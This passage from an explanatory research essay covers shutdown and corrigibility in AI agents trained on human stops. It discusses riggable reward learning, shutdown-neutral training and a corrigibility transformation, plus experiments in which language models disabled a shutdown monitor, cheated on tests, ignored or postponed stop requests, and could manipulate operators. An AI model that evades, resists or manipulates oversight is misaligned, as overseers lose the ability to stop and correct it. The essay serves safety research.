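| Penalty for stops, no task reward | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Task reward, with stops | 4% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, and the sizes of the differences would show how much each cause contributes. Because the rates are so low, the researchers would need about 2,300 independent tests of each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. They should also repeat the training several times, because Ye and colleagues found that some side effects disappeared when they trained on the same data again.

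Another comparison could show whether an agent learns from stops what people object to, or only that being stopped loses it reward. In one group, people would stop the agent when they object to something. Each run in a second group would be paired with a run from the first and stopped at the same step, whatever the agent was doing. Both groups would lose reward to stops equally often, but only the first would receive information about what people want. If faults became rarer only in the first group while resistance rose in both, people's objections would have corrected the agent and the lost reward would have made it resist.

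A company like Cursor could test this more cheaply with data it already collects. It could train two versions of a model on the same sessions and count interruptions in the reward for only one. It could then give both versions the same stop requests using Biyani and colleagues' method, which works on any recorded session. It would also need to track how much work each version attempts and completes, since a version that had learned to evade objections might still stop as soon as anyone asked.

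Such a test would still miss manipulation, which training on stops might encourage. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could score as fully compliant after manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. They suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when a request arrives. Manipulation may be the most important thing to measure in an agent trained on stops, because the agent loses nothing if the stop never happens.

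## Whether an agent can learn from stops and still accept them

An agent has a reason to manipulate its operator only if it gains something by doing so, and learning from stops can give it that reason. Suppose that each stop above the tiles lowers the score the arm will get for crossing them in future. An arm that considers only its current trip has no reason to prevent this. An arm that looks further ahead would lose many fast trips because of one stop, so it does better to cross while the operator is out of the room. The problem arises because the arm can influence the stops from which it learns its goal.

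### When a learner can steer its own goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In their example, a child can ask either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and the answer settles the child's reward function. Becoming a banker is easier than becoming a doctor, so the child scores 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's.

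If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. It learns nothing, since it already knew both answers. It would ask her even if doing so lost it 1 point under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule this out. Let P(h | π) be the probability that policy π leads to the history h, and P(R | h) the probability that the learner assigns to reward function R after that history. On average, the policy leads to the reward function

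sum over h of P(h | π) × (sum over R of P(R | h) R)

Learning is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from any point in the run onwards. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent's actions only help it find out those facts. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the reverse need not hold:

| What the child expects | After asking the mother | After asking the father | Type of learning |
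|---|---|---|---|
| She says banker, he says doctor | Always banker | Always doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |

In the second case, the child can't push the average either way, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent still decides its career. An agent could exploit this kind of influence in a chess game where a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. It normally gets a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to get the point if the other side wins instead. White's win and black's win remain equally likely to become its goal, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch, because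 losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

One of their experiments closely resembles an agent avoiding a stop. An agent in a small grid can walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its score is an even mix of the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns to take the money without asking either of them, because it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1, or 4.9. Under the reward function its parents would have given it, it earns −0.1. Similarly, an arm that stays out of the operator's sight keeps its goal when it could have learned that the goal was wrong.

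Reading a stop as evidence about a fixed preference satisfies the stronger condition if the learner models the operator correctly. In the earlier example, the arm started with a probability of 0.5 that the operator minded the risk to the cup. An attentive operator would stop the arm 57 per cent of the time and otherwise let it continue. A stop raises the probability to 0.77, and continuing lowers it to 0.14. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.5, so letting the operator watch doesn't raise or lower the arm's probability on average.

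Suppose that the arm can block the operator's view, and that the learner still treats silence as coming from someone who is watching. Blocking the view then always lowers the probability to 0.14, so this mistake in the model of the operator makes the learning riggable. For the next trip alone, the arm's expected score is 0.58 points after blocking the view and about 0.25 after an honest test.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward function on what the agent would have learned under some default policy, regardless of what it actually does. In the grid, the default is to go straight to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. An agent trained this way went directly for the stethoscope when both parents would have said "doctor". For the arm, the default might be a standard set of test trips in full view of the operator.

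This remedy requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. People mostly use stops in that situation.

### Using stops as evidence without charging for them

A more practical approach is to send the stop to a separate reward model and keep the reward lost to the stop out of the agent's own training. The reward model uses stops, corrections and any reasons people give to estimate what they want, and the agent trains on the model's scores. When a stop cuts a run short, the agent's learning algorithm fills in the estimated value of the rest of the run, much as safely interruptible algorithms do.

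In the earlier example, the straight route over the tiles scored 6 if nobody intervened and 1 if the operator took over, while the counter scored 4. Suppose the reward model infers from several stops that crossing the tiles should cost 3 points:

| Route and training | Operator watching | Operator away |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, and takeovers reduce the score | 1 | 6 |
| Straight, and stops only inform the reward model | 3 | 3 |
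| Counter, under either training | 4 | 4 |

With the first kind of training, the arm does best by crossing the tiles whenever the operator is away. With separation, it keeps to the counter whether or not anyone is watching, and it gains nothing by evading the operator. It has also corrected its fault, unlike an arm that ignored stops altogether.

The reward model has to stay fixed while the agent trains, so that the agent can't raise its score by influencing the next update. But data from one round shape the reward model for the next, so an agent that planned across rounds could still gain by blocking the operator's view. Developers would therefore need to record whether the operator could see each run, and avoid counting unseen runs as evidence of approval.

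Under this arrangement, the arm also repeats its mistake until the next round of training. Before the stops reach the reward model, someone has to separate those that were objections from those that only marked the end of a shift. The experimental support is indirect, because the agents in Armstrong and colleagues' grid ask questions and nobody stops them. An agent that understands its situation may also work out that a stop would prevent it from finishing, even if no stop ever reduced its reward in training.

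### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to remove that last motive. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Such an agent prefers a better five-minute run to a worse one but has no preference between a five-minute run and a ten-minute run. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

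Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function to train this pattern. The agent faces the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward for collecting a coin is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m means the best short run and the best long run both start with a score of 1. The current attempt is number i, there are k available lengths, and the agent has already chosen the current length a times. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

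Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run three times in a row. On the fourth attempt, the best long run scores 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85, and the best short run scores 0.9^−1.5, or about 1.17. Alternating would score higher overall, but the agent can't remember what it did last time. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can during each run.

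Thornley then needs to show that an agent trained to choose randomly will leave its stop button alone. He proves that POST and several other conditions imply that the agent compares options by their outcomes at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. If disabling the button costs a dollar, the agent is a dollar worse off whether its run is short or long. Disabling the button makes a long run more likely, but the agent ignores that, so it doesn't pay.

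Such an agent can still make plans. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option earns $1 in both a short run and a long run, for a total of $2, while the second earns nothing in the short run and $3 in the long run. If a dollar counts equally in both runs, the agent chooses the second option because its total is higher.

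In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the training on grids that the agents had not seen before. In each grid, an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. Neutrality ran from 0, if the agent always chose the same episode length, to 1, if it chose two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. Two kinds of agent scored about 0.75 on both measures, and they were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

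An expanded account of this work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on simple choices between short and long runs, the models faced 500 new prompts in which they could accept a lower score at each run length to make an early shutdown less likely. This trade always raised the expected score. Qwen's average probability of making it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23.

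This is encouraging because the training included no gambles over shutdown. But 0.30 is still well above zero, and the models chose from written options instead of working with tools. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so was better at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid the topic. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, training cut the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent.

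### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the delay button and reach a coin worth 4. A fully neutral agent averages 3, while an ordinary agent that always presses the button gets 4. If the second coin is worth 100, the averages are 51 and 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares it only with other runs of the same length. Thorstad likens its reasoning to that of someone who doesn't pay taxes because they would be richer without paying, whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

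Thornley had already discussed a similar case. An agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 whichever it chose. Working legally earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more both when the agent is shut down early and when it isn't.

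Thornley's answer is that people can shut the thief down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This rules out the worst outcome, an agent that misbehaves and can't be stopped. But neutrality also means that the threat of a stop doesn't deter the agent. Like the arm that ignores overrides, it will repeat a fault until someone changes its goals, so it needs some other way to learn from stops.

On performance, Thornley replies that real agents rarely have to choose directly between a short run and a long one. Usually every action leaves some chance of each length, and a neutral agent then behaves like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die, but who still saves money and finishes projects. This reply weakens Thorstad's coin example, but neutrality can still hurt performance. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral robot has no reason to spend time recharging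 just to keep running, even when its owner would want it to.

*Towards shutdownable agents* adds that the training takes little compute, since the grid agents overtook ordinary ones within 10 million steps. But Thorstad is worried about whether agents are useful regardless of run length, which the paper acknowledges still needs testing. He also argues more broadly that a loss of usefulness is justified only if serious resistance is likely, and it may not be likely for an agent that sorts boxes.

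### Rewriting the goal so that the agent accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to avoid the performance cost. "Corrigible" here means that the agent has no incentive to avoid changes to its goal that arrive through designated channels. A shutdown counts as one such change. The method converts an existing goal into a corrigible one as follows:

1. Give the agent the option of refusing any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort preventing updates in other ways.
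2. Score each action by what it would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. Have the agent maximise only this immediate score, which it receives when it chooses the action, before anything happens.

As a formula, the new score is

new score = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it doesn't

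Q is the long-run value of action a in situation s under the original goal, and δ is the bonus. Hudson illustrates this with a version of the grid in which an agent can take a detour to disable an interruption tile. The values below are invented, with δ set to 1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse stops | 44 | 44 |
| Go straight, accept stops | 20 | 45 |
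| Disable the tile, refuse stops | 40 | 40 |
| Disable the tile, accept stops | 40 | 41 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses stops. If its designers remove the option to refuse without changing the goal, it takes the detour, because 40 is more than 20. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight and accepts stops. It has no reason to provoke them, since it gets the bonus for being willing to accept a stop, whether or not one comes.

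Hudson proves that the transformed goal leads to the same actions as the original until someone requests an update. In a grid experiment, the agent was meant to disable an unauthorised shutdown tile but accept stops from an authorised one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did both. Agents that earned a bonus for each update, or that had to accept every authorised update, almost never behaved as intended.

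Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent with the transformed goal. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, so they more often accepted shutdown but were no more honest.

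This experiment changed only the prompt, so it may show little more than that models follow clear instructions, as the shutdown tests described earlier also showed. Training on the transformed goal could be harder because the agent needs good predictions of what would happen if it refused a stop. To learn to make those predictions, it may sometimes have to continue the task after choosing to accept the stop, much like the robot that had to ignore some presses.

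The transformation has other gaps. It doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates in ways that don't lower its score, so Hudson advises making any disruption of the channel lower the score at least slightly. The agent may also block a stop by accident, or do damage before anyone can send one. And because the score is calculated as if no stop will take effect, the arm has no reason to put the cup down before a planned shutdown at two o'clock.

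Hudson in turn criticises Thornley's approach for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. A neutral agent gives weight to every possible run length, so it might plan for the unlikely case in which the command fails.

### Training acceptance directly

The simplest approach is to include stop requests in training and reward the agent for obeying them. A developer can also write a rule into the document that describes how its models should behave, for example that a model should stop when an authorised operator asks, say so if it disagrees, and not delay. Thorstad, who doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as others claim, still thinks it reasonable to give agents plenty of experience with shutdown requests in training.

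As with compensating an agent for lost reward, the right amount is hard to set. Too much gives the arm a reason to get itself stopped, and too little gives it a reason to avoid the operator. In Hudson's second grid experiment, the agent was supposed to pick all the fruit it could and accept a new goal if one arrived. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered the new goal. With a large reward for updates, the agent came close to the intended behaviour, but it often passed over ripe fruit beside it to go and get updated.

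Language models can learn a general rule from examples, so they may not need a perfectly balanced reward for every situation. But a model's acceptance of stops in one setting is weak evidence that it will accept them in another. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on real coding sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain orders to stop, three times its overall failure rate in those tests. Kimi K3 failed most often on requests that cited a production emergency, at 7.4 per cent. A developer that trained a model on one wording could easily miss another wording that the model doesn't obey.

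Training can also go too far, since an agent that has learned to obey anything resembling a stop request will obey one from a stranger. The training examples therefore need to include both genuine requests and fake ones that the agent should ignore, with a way to tell them apart.

Direct training also doesn't by itself correct the fault that led to the stop. An arm could halt above the tiles when told to, every day for a year, without learning to avoid them. Acceptance training would keep the operator in control, while training with a separate reward model, built from the same stops, would teach the arm to use the counter.

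### Telling the three responses apart

Whichever method a developer uses, the intervention rate alone can't show whether it worked. The developer also needs to know how often the agent does what people want and how often it obeys test stops. These invented figures are for a coding agent before further training and for three versions it might turn into:

| Version | Interventions per 100 tasks | Tasks done as the user wanted | Test stops obeyed |
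|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 60% | 99% |
| Corrects the fault | 12 | 78% | 99% |
| Evades stops | 12 | 45% | 99% |
| Resists stops | 12 | 62% | 80% |

Judged by the first column of figures alone, all three versions improved by the same 60 per cent. The evading version attempts less, perhaps by asking needless questions or making only trivial edits, so users have less to interrupt. It still stops whenever anyone asks, so a shutdown test wouldn't detect the evasion. The resisting version does slightly more of its work the way users want, but some of their stops no longer take effect and so aren't counted.

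The measures have to be independent. If "success" means that nobody intervened, the second measure repeats the first. The developer could instead judge success by running hidden tests on the finished code, or by asking reviewers to assess it without knowing which version produced it. All versions should get the same tasks, and a task that the agent declines or leaves half done should count as a failure. The log should include every attempt to stop the agent, whether or not the agent halted.

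The developer can insert test stops into its own users' recorded sessions, as Biyani and colleagues did with SWE-chat. A model might behave better when it knows it is being tested, and outside judges found tests built from real conversations harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmarks.

Scoring should cover what the agent does as well as what it says. On the two programming benchmarks, only 17 and 29 per cent of the failures involved an explicit refusal or request for delay, and in most of the others the agent issued the next command. In the real coding sessions, 18.5 per cent of the failures came from agents that agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

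Developers also need to test stops at different points in a task. On one benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a session to 6.1 per cent near the end. On the other benchmark, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent. A developer that tested only near the start would have underestimated DeepSeek's later failure rate and overestimated Qwen's.
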